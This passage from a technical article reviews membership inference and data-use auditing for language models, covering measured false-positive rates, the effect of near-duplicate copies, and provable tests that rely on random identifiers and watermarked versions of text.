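| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.19% |

At the 0.1% false-positive threshold, the test caught nine of the 4,832 members and wrongly flagged four non-members. If the scores followed bell curves, tightening the threshold from 1% to 0.1% would double the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of membership, from 10 to 20. With the real scores, that factor fell from 3.8 to about 2. Nine correct flags and four false ones are too few to measure the factor well, but these results provide no evidence that the stricter threshold made flags more trustworthy.

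The differences within pairs show why, as their standard deviation was 0.0309, larger than their average. If they had followed a bell curve, the test would have picked out the inserted document in about 76% of pairs, not the observed 85%. Most differences were therefore small and in the right direction, while a few documents had extreme scores in either direction. The many small differences raise the AUC, but the extreme scores set the threshold at a low FPR.

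### Gains without training on the document

Non-members also scored above zero. The documents left out of the pairs gained 0.0243 per token on average, slightly more than the effect of inserting a document, even though neither model had trained on them. ArXiv papers gained the most, 0.0421, compared with 0.0107 for Wikipedia pages and 0.0066 for StackExchange posts.

The likely reason is that the team's model had trained on thousands of extra arXiv papers, which made it better at predicting arXiv papers in general. These papers supplied 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens. Differences in hardware and software may also have contributed, since the institute used 256 graphics processors and Banaei's team used 16. But two of the institute's runs with different seeds differed by almost nothing on average, and they differed much less on individual documents than the team's and the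 institute's models did.

For an arXiv paper, the gain from training on similar papers (0.0421) was almost twice the further gain from training on the paper itself (0.0232). A tester who compared the two models and treated any increase as evidence of membership would mostly be detecting training on similar papers.

This also explains part of the weak result at low FPRs. A single threshold for all documents has to be high enough to exclude the highest-scoring non-members, which are mostly arXiv papers, so a StackExchange post has to score above a threshold determined mostly by arXiv papers. Giving each source its own threshold raised the TPR at a 1% FPR from 3.8% to 16.5% on average. The last column below shows the TPR we would expect if member and non-member scores followed bell curves of equal width with the same AUC.

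| Source | Effect of insertion | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange posts | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% | 57% |
| Wikipedia pages missing from the training snapshot | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% | 30% |
| Wikipedia pages created after the cutoff | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% | 24% |
| arXiv papers | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Openings of arXiv papers | 0.0264 | 0.713 | 2.8% | 6% |

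For StackExchange posts and full arXiv papers, the AUC now predicts the TPR fairly well, so much of their apparent weakness came from mixing sources. The TPR for Wikipedia is still far below what its AUC predicts. The effect of insertion is similar for StackExchange and arXiv, but the test does far better on StackExchange because scores vary less there. These rates are rough because, with 1,000 non-members, only ten false positives determine the threshold, and the openings of arXiv papers had only 250 non-members.

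### Allowing for noise within a document

Some documents get a high score because a few tokens happened to become much more likely. The team's standardised ratio reduces this effect by dividing a document's average gain by its standard error, estimated from how much the gains vary between tokens. For example, a hypothetical document with an average gain of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.01 scores 5, while one with an average gain of 0.08 and a standard error of 0.04 scores 2.

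This barely changed the AUC, which rose from 0.767 to 0.778, but the TPR rose from 3.8% to 8.8% at a 1% FPR and from 0.19% to 2.94% at a 0.1% FPR. At the 0.1% FPR, the test identified about 142 members instead of nine. With separate thresholds for each source, the TPR at a 1% FPR reached 31.4%.

Treating the standardised ratio as an ordinary test statistic, with the usual threshold of 2.33 for an FPR of 1%, would have wrongly flagged 48% of non-members, because the general improvement on similar documents had raised their scores too. The team could set a correct threshold only because they had a set of matched non-members.

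The results also depend on the reference model. The next table compares three: the control, which no outsider would have; another of the institute's runs, which used the same data in a different order; and the checkpoint from before mid-training.

| Reference model | Score | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR, one threshold | TPR at 1% FPR, threshold per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-seed control | Plain | 0.767 | 3.8% | 16.5% |
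| Same-seed control | Standardised | 0.778 | 8.8% | 31.4% |
| Different data order | Plain | 0.745 | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| Different data order | Standardised | 0.725 | 8.1% | 20.2% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Plain | 0.603 | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Standardised | 0.562 | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Changing the data order only slightly weakened the test, which is encouraging for someone who could retrain the model. However, that reference used the developer's exact mixture of data, which an outsider would have to reconstruct. With the earlier checkpoint, the test was barely better than guessing at a 1% FPR. For the different data order, the standardised score also had a lower AUC than the plain one but more than twice its TPR, so the better score depends on which measure is used.

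### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of times a document appeared. For arXiv papers inserted once, twice, four times and eight times, the TPR at a 1% FPR was 6%, 14%, 41% and 79%. These percentages are approximate, because there were only about 100 pairs at each repetition level and each threshold depended on one or two non-members. Still, they suggest that a widely copied article is much easier to detect than one that appeared on a single website.

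The trace of a single exposure faded as training continued. The team measured it at 24 checkpoints. Documents inserted early left a stronger trace than those inserted late, because the training recipe gradually reduces the size of each adjustment to the weights. However, at most 21% of the early trace remained at the end of training, compared with about 82% of the late one. The two effects almost cancelled out, so early and late documents were about equally detectable at the end. This might not be true with a different training schedule.

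Developers usually turn a model like this into a chatbot through post-training, which includes training on example conversations and rewarding good answers. Banaei and colleagues applied the institute's full post-training recipe to both their model and the control. On average, 89% of the effect remained. The AUC fell to 0.697, while the TPR at a 1% FPR rose from 3.8% to 4.7%.

But post-training changed which documents stood out. The correlation between a pair's difference before post-training and its difference afterwards was only 0.32. The AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745 for StackExchange posts and rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737, for arXiv papers. The high detection rate for StackExchange posts therefore may not carry over to the chatbots that people use.

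### Naming documents or testing a collection

At a 1% false-positive rate, the plain score had a precision of 79% when half the candidates were members, 17% when one in 20 was, and 0.8% when one in 500 was. One in 500 is close to the share of training chunks that the team replaced.

The team also tried to limit the false-discovery rate to 5% with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, comparing each candidate with 3,865 non-members. With the plain score, they flagged no documents when members made up half of the candidates or fewer. With the standardised ratio and equal numbers of members and non-members, they flagged on average 54 of the 4,832 members, along with three non-members. When at most one candidate in 20 was a member, they flagged essentially no documents.

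Screening each source separately worked much better. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the standardised ratio flagged 1,265 members and 36 non-members. The plain score flagged 617 members, 593 of them StackExchange posts. The standardised ratio flagged only 48 of the 1,982 arXiv papers. Single documents can therefore sometimes be identified, but the successes were mostly short posts, and they required a nearly perfect reference and matched non-members.

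Testing a whole collection is far easier than testing a single document. If a developer used either all or none of a publisher's many documents, the random variation between documents averages out while the effect of training remains. The team estimated that 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting training, with a 5% chance of a false positive. When they repeatedly drew 13 pairs from their data, the test detected training 81% of the time. Seven pairs were enough with the standardised ratio, while the plain score required 87 when the earlier checkpoint was the reference.

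A 5% chance of a false accusation is 50 times the 0.1% standard for single records. The number of pairs needed grows with the square of the sum of two normal quantiles, one for the false-positive rate and one for the power. Going from 5% to 0.1% raises that sum from 1.645 + 0.842 to 3.090 + 0.842, which multiplies the number of pairs by 2.5. A collection-level test at 0.1% would therefore need about 31 pairs with the control, or more than 200 with the earlier checkpoint. These figures are rough because they assume that averages over pairs are normally distributed far into the tail. By this estimate, the same score that identifies 0.19% of individual members at this false-positive rate would detect a collection of 31 about 80% of the time.

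Scoring more text from a single document helps only up to a point. For long arXiv papers, the AUC rose from 0.587 with the first 16 tokens to 0.726 with the first 4,096, but scoring the rest of the paper added only about 0.003. By then, most of the remaining uncertainty came from differences between documents, which a longer sample of one document can't remove. An author with one novel may therefore gain much less from testing every chapter than a newspaper gains from testing many articles. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) also combined evidence, adding up paragraph scores to test whole documents and datasets. They describe the result as the first successful membership attack on pretrained and fine-tuned language models.

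The number 13 comes from a single experiment with a model far smaller than current commercial ones. Banaei and colleagues inserted all the documents together, so they can't say what the result would have been for a document inserted alone. They also placed each document at the start of a training window, which may have made it easier to detect. They chose the plain score before the experiment but added the standardised ratio, the separate thresholds and the collection test afterwards. They had only one control model, so they couldn't run LiRA in full, and they didn't try attacks that use the model's weights or gradients.

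The collection test also depends on comparable non-members. When it compared 13 arXiv papers that neither model had trained on with StackExchange posts, it wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers would not have corrected this, because the general improvement on arXiv papers doesn't average out.

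## Can an outsider know the false-positive rate for a deployed model?

Banaei's team could measure error rates because they had a nearly identical model and a set of documents randomly kept out of training. An author who suspects that a commercial chatbot was trained on their work has neither. Zhang and colleagues argue that such an outsider can't put any limit on a membership test's false-positive rate, and therefore can't use the test to prove that a model was trained on a particular record. Their argument largely holds for a single record and a model with secret training data, but it doesn't rule out some weaker claims.

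### The rate an accuser needs

Zhang and colleagues define the null hypothesis with a thought experiment. A developer collects a dataset D that includes the record x, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove x before training. Under the null hypothesis, the developer removed it. The FPR is

FPR = P[the test flags x, given a model trained on D without x],

where the probability comes from the randomness of training and of the test itself. The record stays fixed and the model varies, as in Attack R.

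This makes the null hypothesis precise, because everything except x stays the same.

An outsider can't run this experiment. They don't know the rest of D, and developers of commercial models seldom publish their full training procedure. Even with both, by the earlier calculation, they would have to train a large model 3,000 times without the record, and get no false positives, to show that the FPR is at most 0.1%.

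An outsider can't use laboratory error rates as the false-positive rate for a deployed model. A researcher can test an attack on the Pythia models, which have a known random split between members and non-members, but the resulting rate applies only to those models and documents.

### Testing other documents instead

The usual substitute is to keep the one available model and vary the record. The accuser collects documents that were certainly not in the model's training data, runs the test on them, and reports the share that the test flags.

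Zhang and colleagues show how this can fail with an example they call the "bad" model. Suppose that models trained without x have a loss on x of 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on randomness in training. Their loss on every other non-member is 1. The test flags a record if its loss is below 0.5. An accuser who tries it on 10,000 other non-members gets no false positives. The usual calculation then puts the FPR below about 0.03%, but the true rate for x is one half. Testing more non-members wouldn't help, because the problem affects only x and the accuser has only one model.

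The example is artificial, but it shows how far the FPR for one record over many models can be from the FPR for many records on one model. Cooper and colleagues point out that each rate needs a different kind of exchangeability. The first rate requires the target model to look like another draw from the models trained without the record, and a difference in hardware could be enough to violate this. Their own test controls the second rate, which requires the record to look like another draw from the non-members it is compared with.

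If the second condition holds, Cooper and colleagues can guarantee an FPR as low as 1/(N + 1) with N non-members, without assuming a distribution of scores. For 0.1%, 999 non-members are enough. But the guarantee is an average over randomly drawn records, so the owner of x could still wrongly accuse the developer half the time.

Lawsuits also don't involve randomly drawn records. If 10,000 authors whose books the developer never used each run a test with an average FPR of 0.1%, the test will wrongly flag about ten of them, and those ten are the ones with a reason to sue.

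### Non-members from just after the cutoff

The comparison also requires non-members that resemble the disputed record. Das and colleagues used blind classifiers to show that articles written long after a model's training cutoff don't meet this requirement. Documents from just before and just after the cutoff are a closer match. Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from the month before and the month after the February 2023 cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open language model. Simple classifiers couldn't tell the two groups apart.

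This helps only someone whose work appeared in the right few weeks. A novelist whose book came out in 1997 can't find recent non-members that resemble it in the same way.

It also tends to select records that the model is unlikely to have memorised. A cutoff date is the date of the newest training data, but the developer may have collected some sources much earlier. If it downloaded arXiv a year before the cutoff, no paper from the final month is a member, even if the model trained on every paper posted before the download. Recent documents have also had less time to be copied across the web, and a document is much easier to detect when the training data contains repeated copies. So the test has the least power on these records, where its FPR is easiest to estimate.

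Zhang and colleagues add that the official cutoff date may be wrong. Developers can update a model without changing the date, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material. This objection is less serious than the others, because supposed non-members that are really members will tend to have higher scores, which raises the threshold. Cooper and colleagues point out that such contamination can only make their test more conservative, reducing its power without producing extra false accusations.

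### Near-copies and the composite null

Suppose 50 newspapers print the same agency story with small edits, and a developer trains on one version. The other 49 are non-members, but the model will predict all of them unusually well. A publisher who owns one of the 49 may get a positive result for a copy that the developer never used.

*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* treats this as a problem with the null hypothesis. A record can be in the training data or not, and so can a near-copy of it, which gives four possible worlds:

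| | No near-copy in training | Near-copy in training |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact record absent** | Clean absence | Near-copy only |
| **Exact record present** | Record only | Both |

"The exact record was absent" covers both worlds in the top row, so the null hypothesis is composite. A tester usually sets the threshold with reference models from the clean-absence world. Let P₀₀ be the FPR in that world and P₀₁ the FPR when only a near-copy is present. The worst-case FPR is then the larger of P₀₀ and P₀₁. If a share π of absent records have a near-copy in the training data, the average FPR is

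(1 − π)·P₀₀ + π·P₀₁.

This proposition follows from the definitions and holds for any test. It means limiting P₀₀ to 0.1% does not limit the FPR for the claim the publisher wants to make. If P₀₁ is close to 100%, the average rate doubles to 0.2% when only one absent record in a thousand has a near-copy in the training data.

### How often near-copies trigger a false flag

To measure P₀₁, the researchers took 200 families of similar passages from CC-News, a public collection of news articles, along with 100 control passages that had no near-copies. They measured similarity by the Jaccard index, the number of five-token sequences that two passages share divided by the number that appear in either. Two passages with 100 distinct sequences each reach an index of 0.5 when they share 67. Nearly all the families had an index between 0.5 and 1, and they removed identical copies.

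They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B 128 times, half the time with the near-copies in the data and half without. In every run, they chose independently at random whether to include each exact passage. They set LiRA's thresholds using models trained without the near-copies, as an auditor who didn't know about the near-copies would. At an intended FPR of 1%, LiRA flagged 99.7% of the absent passages whose near-copies were in the training data.

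It also flagged essentially all the passages that really were present, so a flag was no longer useful evidence about the exact record. A flag multiplied the odds of membership by about 62 without near-copies, but only by about 1 with them.

The next table gives this result and several variations. In each row, the exact passages were absent from training, but other versions of them were present.

| Experiment | Intended FPR | Absent passages flagged |
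|---|---|---|
| CC-News, separate threshold for each passage | 1% | 99.7% |
| CC-News, one threshold for all | 1% | 61% |
| CC-News, one threshold for all | 5% | 88% |
| WikiText-103 | 1% | 81% |
| CC-News after deduplication, similarity 0.5 to 0.7 | 5% | 92% |
| CC-News after deduplication, similarity 0.7 to 0.8 | 5% | 99% |
| CC-News, paraphrases instead of near-copies | 5% | 10% |

With a single threshold for all passages and an intended FPR of 5%, the test flagged only 1.2% of the control passages, so the threshold wasn't simply too lax. The problem also wasn't specific to one score, because four scores designed for language models flagged between 58% and 97% of the absent passages at the same intended FPR.

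The WikiText-103 experiment used 96 small GPT-2 models and 56 passages with natural near-copies. When the near-copies were left out of training, the test flagged 1.4% of absent passages, close to the intended 1%. An auditor who knew about the near-copies and trained reference models with them could still identify the exact passage almost perfectly. The exact passage therefore left its own trace, but an auditor who didn't know about the near-copies couldn't separate that trace from theirs.

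Developers commonly remove near-duplicates before training, so the researchers deleted every CC-News family with a similarity of 0.8 or more and retrained the models. The test still flagged 92% to 99% of the absent passages in the less similar families that the filter kept. It also flagged about 70% of the absent passages whose closest copies the filter had removed, because less similar versions remained.

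Paraphrases had a much smaller effect. The researchers had a language model rewrite each passage and kept the eight versions that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. Training on these raised the false-positive rate to 10%, twice the intended 5% but far below the 88% for near-copies, so the test was responding mostly to wording. But meaning can matter with heavier training. When the researchers trained GPT-2 for several passes over another news dataset, they could detect the presence of paraphrases with an AUC of 0.89.

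The 99.7% figure is not an estimate of the error rate for commercial chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned a fairly small model on several thousand passages, so each passage had far more influence than it would among trillions of tokens. In Banaei and colleagues' more realistic experiment, even the exact document was usually hard to detect after one exposure, and a single near-copy should be no easier to detect. The risk of error is greatest for text that exists in many versions, which is also the text a membership test is most likely to flag.

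Such text is common. In a sample of 40,000 CC-News passages, the researchers found 1,726 families of passages with a similarity of at least 0.5. Each family has at least two passages, so at least 8.6% of the sample had a near-copy. If the same share of absent records had a near-copy in the training data, and the test behaved as it did here, the actual FPR would average about 10% when the intended FPR was 1%.

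### Can the auditor allow for near-copies?

An auditor could set the threshold for the worst case, so that records absent from the training data are seldom flagged even when they have near-copies. On CC-News, with one threshold for all passages, this reduced the worst-case FPR from 88% to 5%. But the TPR fell from 34% to zero for members without near-copies, and from 99% to 17% for members with them.

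An auditor could also add the near-copies to the reference models' training data. The FPR returned to the intended 5% when all eight versions of a passage were included, but it was 6% with four, 19% with two and 70% with one. An auditor with a short list of known reprints might manage this, but nobody can list every mirrored page and lightly edited version on the web. The auditor also doesn't know which versions the developer used.

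Near-copies in the training data pose a further problem for auditing image classifiers. When the data already held eight near-copies of a CIFAR-10 picture, adding the picture itself barely changed the model's score. The AUC for detecting the exact picture was 0.52, close to chance, so changing the threshold would not fix the test.

### How an accused developer might respond

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had already described how this weakness could be used in court. An auditor gives a judge a list of flagged records and shows that the test has a low FPR on the auditor's own data. The developer can respond without knowing how the test works, by finding non-members that closely resemble the flagged records. If the test flags many of those too, the judge dismisses the case.

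They tried this with image classifiers, searching a large public dataset for the pictures that the classifier represented most similarly to the flagged ones. For LiRA on two CIFAR-10 models, the FPR on these pictures was 32 and 103 times the FPR on the auditor's data. For an attack by Watson and colleagues, which compares a record's loss with its average loss in models trained without it, the FPR was up to 1,842 times as high.

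Because these large factors multiply tiny rates, LiRA's FPR on the lookalikes was still only about 1%, and the highest rate for Watson and colleagues' attack was about 5%. A judge might reasonably find such a test useful, but the auditor's claim of one false flag in several thousand would be wrong for the records in dispute.

Rezaei and Liu compare this with forensic science. Analysts calculate the chance of a coincidental DNA match for the relevant population, because genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. In firearms studies, examiners matching ammunition to guns had an FPR of 0.02% when the right gun was always among the options and 1.5% when it might be missing. By the same logic, the FPR that matters for a news story is the rate among similar news stories, including those with versions in the training data.

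Ertan and colleagues consider a case in which a prosecutor has a suspect text, the accused developer may have paraphrased its data before training, and the judge can't inspect that data. They argue that a test is reliable enough for court only if paraphrasing the text barely changes the test's score.

To test the effect of paraphrasing, they built a tool that leaves headings, citations and code unchanged, generates three rewrites of each prose section, and picks the one that best combines similar meaning with different wording. A harsher version also removes the document's structure and its names, numbers and dates. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for three passes over the original or rewritten text, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. They then ran nine tests, using the original text as the query. The table shows results for the strongest test, averaged over five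 kinds of text. This test compares the model with a reference model.

| Text used for fine-tuning | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 17% |
| Paraphrased | 0.71 | 6% |
| Paraphrased, with structure and facts removed | 0.60 | 2% |

Paraphrasing didn't make the models less useful. When other language models graded their answers, the average score was 52.8 after training on paraphrases, 49.5 after training on the originals and 47.8 without fine-tuning. Training on the originals raised the score by only 1.7 points, so these grades may not be a sensitive measure of what the models learned. Some evidence survived paraphrasing when the team trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8.

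If a developer trained only on a paraphrase of a record, a negative result is correct when the question is whether they trained on the exact record. It is a miss only if the accuser's complaint is that the developer used the work in some form, which is the complaint Ertan and colleagues have in mind. They require a test to give every rewrite of a text the same score, but such a test could never show which version the developer used. The accuser therefore has to decide, before choosing a test, whether to claim that the developer used the exact text or used the work in some form.

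### Retraining from an open recipe

One reply to Zhang and colleagues is that some developers publish their data and training recipes, so outsiders can train good reference models. For OLMo 2, Banaei and colleagues found that a reference model trained on the same data in a different order achieved 92% of the near-twin's AUC advantage over chance.

Their measurements also suggest that random variation between training runs matters less than the "bad" model example might imply. On documents that neither model had trained on, the difference between two official runs had a standard deviation of 0.0075 per token, about a third of the average effect of training on a document. If this were the only noise and it were normally distributed, a test at 0.1% FPR would catch roughly 44% of members with an average effect, whereas the team measured 0.19%. Much of the extra noise probably came from the thousands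 of other documents inserted at the same time.

So for an outsider, not knowing the rest of the training data may be a bigger obstacle than being unable to repeat the training run. An open recipe solves this only if it includes the exact data mixture, as it did here. Outsiders can then use it to support claims about how often a test wrongly flags similar documents on that model, or about whether the developer used a whole collection. But anyone with the complete training data can also search it for the record, so they don't need the test to prove membership. If the recipe describes the data only loosely, the FPR remains uncertain.

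### Retraining under supervision

A court or regulator could ask a developer with secret training data to train new models without the record in question, under supervision. Zhang and colleagues accept that membership tests are sound when someone controls the training process and can retrain in this way. The developer would keep its data private, and an independent expert would check that the new models differed only in the ways agreed.

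Retraining would take a lot of compute at low false-positive rates. If the expert ranks the original model's score among those of the retrained models, 19 new models are enough for a false-positive rate of 5%, but 0.1% requires 999, unless the expert assumes a shape for the tail of the score distribution. Repeating only the last stage of training would take less compute, but it would work only for records that first appeared in that stage.

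The supervisor would also have to decide whether to remove only the claimant's version, which would show what that copy added to the model, or every near-copy as well, which would show what the work as a whole added.

A developer has to find a record before removing it, and finding it shows that it was in the training set. Supervised retraining is therefore more useful for claims about influence, such as whether the model would still reproduce a passage without the claimant's copy. To determine whether an exact record was in the training set, *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* recommends inspecting the set, or relying on signed lists of its contents or access logs.

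### Claiming less than the exact record

An accuser can also argue only that the developer trained on some version of the content, not necessarily an exact copy. In the CC-News experiment, the near-copies that made the test for exact passages unreliable were easy to detect, with an AUC of 0.98. At an intended FPR of 1%, a positive result multiplied the odds that a near-copy was present by about nine.

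Most of the false flags in the CC-News experiment count as correct under Cooper and colleagues' looser definition of membership, which also includes near-duplicates.

The change doesn't let a tester measure the false-positive rate for a secret model. The tester now needs models trained without any version of the text, or non-members that match it closely and have no near-copies in the training data. Related documents can still mislead the test, as they did when training on thousands of arXiv papers made other arXiv papers more predictable.

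Whether the weaker claim is enough depends on the dispute. An author who objects to any use of a novel's text may not care which copy the developer found. The copy matters to a newspaper that licenses its own edition of an agency story, because the developer may have lawfully obtained the story from another newspaper, and the test would give much the same result either way.

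## Which tests have a provable false-positive rate without retraining the model?

An outsider can't sample models trained without a given record, but a text's owner can choose part of the text at random before publishing it. If the developer never trains on the text, the model can't depend on that choice, so the owner can calculate how often chance alone would produce a given test result.

### Ranking a random string

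Zhang and colleagues argued that ordinary membership tests can't support an accusation, but they also describe tests that can. In one of their examples, a news publisher adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. When a developer releases a model, the publisher computes the model's loss on the real identifier and on others it could have drawn, then ranks all N candidates from lowest loss to highest. If the publisher makes an accusation only when the real identifier is among the first k, the FPR is at most k/N.

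1. Take any model that the developer could have trained without the identifier, and hold it fixed. Its losses put the N candidates in a fixed order.
2. At most k candidates can be in the first k places. If tied candidates all take the lowest place they share, ties can only reduce that number.
3. The publisher drew the identifier uniformly at random, and the model doesn't depend on the draw. The chance that the real identifier is in the first k places is therefore at most k/N.
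4. This limit holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over the randomness of training.

An FPR of 0.1% requires at least 1,000 candidates, and with exactly 1,000 the real identifier must rank first. The publisher can draw the other 999 at random from the billion possible nine-digit identifiers, because under the null hypothesis each of the 1,000 strings is equally likely to rank first. Scoring 999,999 alternatives allows an FPR of one in a million.

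The proof needs no assumption about how the developer trained the model. Like Cooper and colleagues' guarantee, it limits only an average false-positive rate, here averaged over draws of the string. A publisher who happened to draw a string that a "bad" model treats oddly could still be wrong half the time.

A court would also need proof that the publisher drew the "real" identifier before seeing the model's losses. A publisher who chose it afterwards could always win, so the publisher should deposit a record of the draw with a third party before publication.

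Random identifiers also help distinguish near-copies. Each newspaper that prints an agency story can add its own random string, and training a model on one edition does not systematically make another edition's string more likely than other random strings.

### Combining several draws

A publisher with many marked articles can combine their results, so no single identifier has to rank first. Suppose it gives 20 articles separate random identifiers and counts how many rank in the top 10% of their candidates. On average, two would do so by chance, and the probability of eight or more is only about 0.04%. A test that requires at least eight therefore has an FPR below 0.1%.

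Taking all 20 scores from one model isn't a problem here, though it made error rates hard to calculate in earlier examples. With the model held fixed, the only randomness is in the 20 draws, which the publisher made independently.

*Data Taggants* (2024) uses the same reasoning for image classifiers. The owner creates several key patterns, assigns each a random class label, and subtly alters the published dataset so that a model trained on it will tend to predict those labels for the keys. The owner counts how many keys have their label among the model's top few predictions. With 1,000 classes and ten predictions per key, a model that wasn't trained on the dataset would have a 1% chance of success on each key. At least three successes on ten keys would happen by chance about once in 9,000 audits. The owner needs the model's predicted classes but not its probabilities.

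### Published text and unpublished drafts

Dataset inference tries to get a similar guarantee without adding anything to the text. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) consider a writer who suspects that a developer trained a model on their books. A trusted arbiter with access to the model's token probabilities compares the model's behaviour on the published books with its behaviour on comparable text that the developer couldn't have had, such as unpublished drafts. The method combines several membership scores and tests the whole collection at once.

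Zhang and colleagues object that drafts usually differ from finished text. Because the published version is an edited article and not a random draw from the set, a model may find it more predictable than the drafts even if it was trained on neither.

Their second objection applies even if the original text was chosen at random. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so the first book could equally well have been *Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone*. Suppose also that a developer removes every excerpt of the books from its data and trains only on permissively licensed text, such as Wikipedia. The published book will still be more predictable to the model than a copy with every "Harry Potter" changed to "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer trained on the book.

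The draw was fair in this example, but it affected the model through other people's writing. Measuring the true false-positive rate would require replacing Harry Potter with Leo Osborne across the web, changing everything the name had influenced, and then training a new model.

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) removes the need for token probabilities, which makes dataset inference easier to use on commercial models. The method stops working when the developer used fewer than half of the owner's samples. It also doesn't resolve either objection, since both concern the comparison text.

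Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) reply to the second objection in *STAMP Your Content*. Their method compares a published text with private versions that have the same meaning but different wording. A review or encyclopedia article about the published text should make all the versions more predictable without favouring the public one, because they share the same subject, as they would in the Harry Potter example.

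This answer works well for pages that discuss a work, but less well for pages that quote it. A quotation repeats the public wording, so a model trained on the quotation may favour the public version even if the developer never used the owner's page. A positive result would then show only that the developer trained on the owner's wording from some source. Zhang and colleagues address this by using a meaningless string, perhaps hidden in the page's code, that no reader would have a reason to quote.

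### Drawing the published version at random

STAMP works as follows.

1. A language model rewrites each document several times. Each rewrite uses a different random key, which splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the rewriting model slightly favours the green ones. This is a watermark.
2. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private.
3. The owner measures a suspect model's perplexity, a measure of surprise that rises with the loss, on the public version and subtracts the average for the private versions.
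4. A paired t-test checks whether these differences are below zero on average across the documents.

Rastogi and colleagues continued training Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included four watermarked benchmarks. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data. The test's p-values ranged from 0.0000066 to 0.0007, so it would detect all four benchmarks at an FPR of 0.1%. Ordinary membership scores had AUCs of about 0.5 on the same data. Dataset inference was significant at the 5% level on two benchmarks when it used other unseen questions for comparison, and on none when it used the private rewrites.

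STAMP also detected a set of 500 paper abstracts, with a p-value of about 3 in a trillion. For 44 posts from a newsletter, the p-value was 0.0024, which would pass at a 1% false-positive rate but not at 0.1%. Using watermarked rewrites instead of ordinary ones reduced the benchmark p-values by factors of roughly 18 to 210.

The guarantee depends on how the owner assigns the keys. If one key covers a whole collection, the owner has made only one random choice, and the model may happen to assign higher probability to that key's green words. With one public version and five private ones, the random draw alone can't guarantee an FPR below one in six. The t-test gives much smaller p-values by also assuming that the model doesn't generally assign higher probability to any one key's words. Rastogi and colleagues checked this by testing unseen text with the same public keys, and found p-values between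 0.07 and 0.73. These results are reassuring, but six checks are too few to verify an FPR of 0.1%. An owner can avoid the assumption by drawing the public version separately for each document, which STAMP allows.

*CleanScore* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on the public version of each benchmark question with its accuracy on other versions. If the public version was chosen at random, shuffling the labels within each question gives an exact test. With only 100 questions and a 5% FPR, this test detected a ten-point advantage 77% of the time on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and 95% of the time on ARC, a set of science questions. But when the public versions differed from the others in form, the test gave false positives in more than two-thirds of audits without contamination.

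Rastogi and colleagues found a similar problem with comparing human writing and machine rewrites. On four of five datasets, a simple word-counting classifier told the two apart with an AUC above 0.8. It did no better than chance at distinguishing two rewrites made with different keys.

In *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024) have the data owner make two versions of each picture or sentence, publish one chosen by a separate coin flip, and hide the other. An auditor can then compare the two using any membership score. If the developer didn't use the data, the published version wins each comparison with probability one half, however poor the score is. With ten pairs, the probability of ten wins is 1 in 1,024, just under 0.1%. With 100 pairs, 66 wins are enough to keep the false-positive rate below 0.1%, and with 1,000 pairs, 550.

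Querying a commercial model costs money, so the procedure examines the pairs in random order and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value would raise the FPR, so the procedure uses a sequence of confidence intervals that remain valid whenever the owner stops. The guarantee is conservative. For 1,000 pairs and an FPR of 5%, the owner needs at least 562 wins under the paper's settings, whereas an owner who queried every pair before testing would need only 527.

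Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 sentences, of which 1,000 were marked, and repeated this 20 times for each of three datasets. With the false-positive rate limited to 5%, the test detected the marked sentences in all 20 runs on every dataset after one pass over the data. Detecting the same sentences among trillions of pretraining tokens would be much harder. On image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with only predicted labels available, the test succeeded in all 20 runs when marked pictures made up 10% of the training data, but in only eight when they made up 1%.

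The test made no false detections in 20 runs on models trained without the marked data. Twenty runs are far too few to confirm the 5% limit, which rests on the coin flips and the proof.

### How often a mark has to appear

A valid test may still have little power. STAMP detected text that appeared only once in the training data, but it needed many documents. With 600 questions, its average p-value was around 0.001. The results barely weakened as the training data grew from 4 to 6 billion tokens, but commercial developers train on trillions. The experiment also added the benchmarks during continued training, and Banaei and colleagues found that traces fade as training goes on.

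Repeating one mark across many documents also increases a test's power. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) adds the same random string to every document in a collection. The owner then compares the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings, as in the rank test. In the small models trained for the paper, longer strings gave stronger results because their average loss varies less by chance. A test on a nine-digit identifier is therefore probably weak, though still valid. Adding the string to more than about 200 documents brought little further benefit.

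Wei and colleagues then looked for natural examples in BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its training data contains many cryptographic hashes, which are fixed-length codes that look random. Some 128-character hashes stood out by more than ten standard deviations after 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed more than 100 occurrences for strong results. Across all lengths, detection at a threshold of two standard deviations was reliable above about 90 occurrences. An FPR of 0.1% requires a threshold of about 3.1 standard deviations, which would probably take more occurrences to reach.

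Repeated occurrences in one document contribute less to the test result than occurrences spread across many. Two long hashes were frequent but gave weak results because most of their occurrences were in a single document and they appeared in few training batches.

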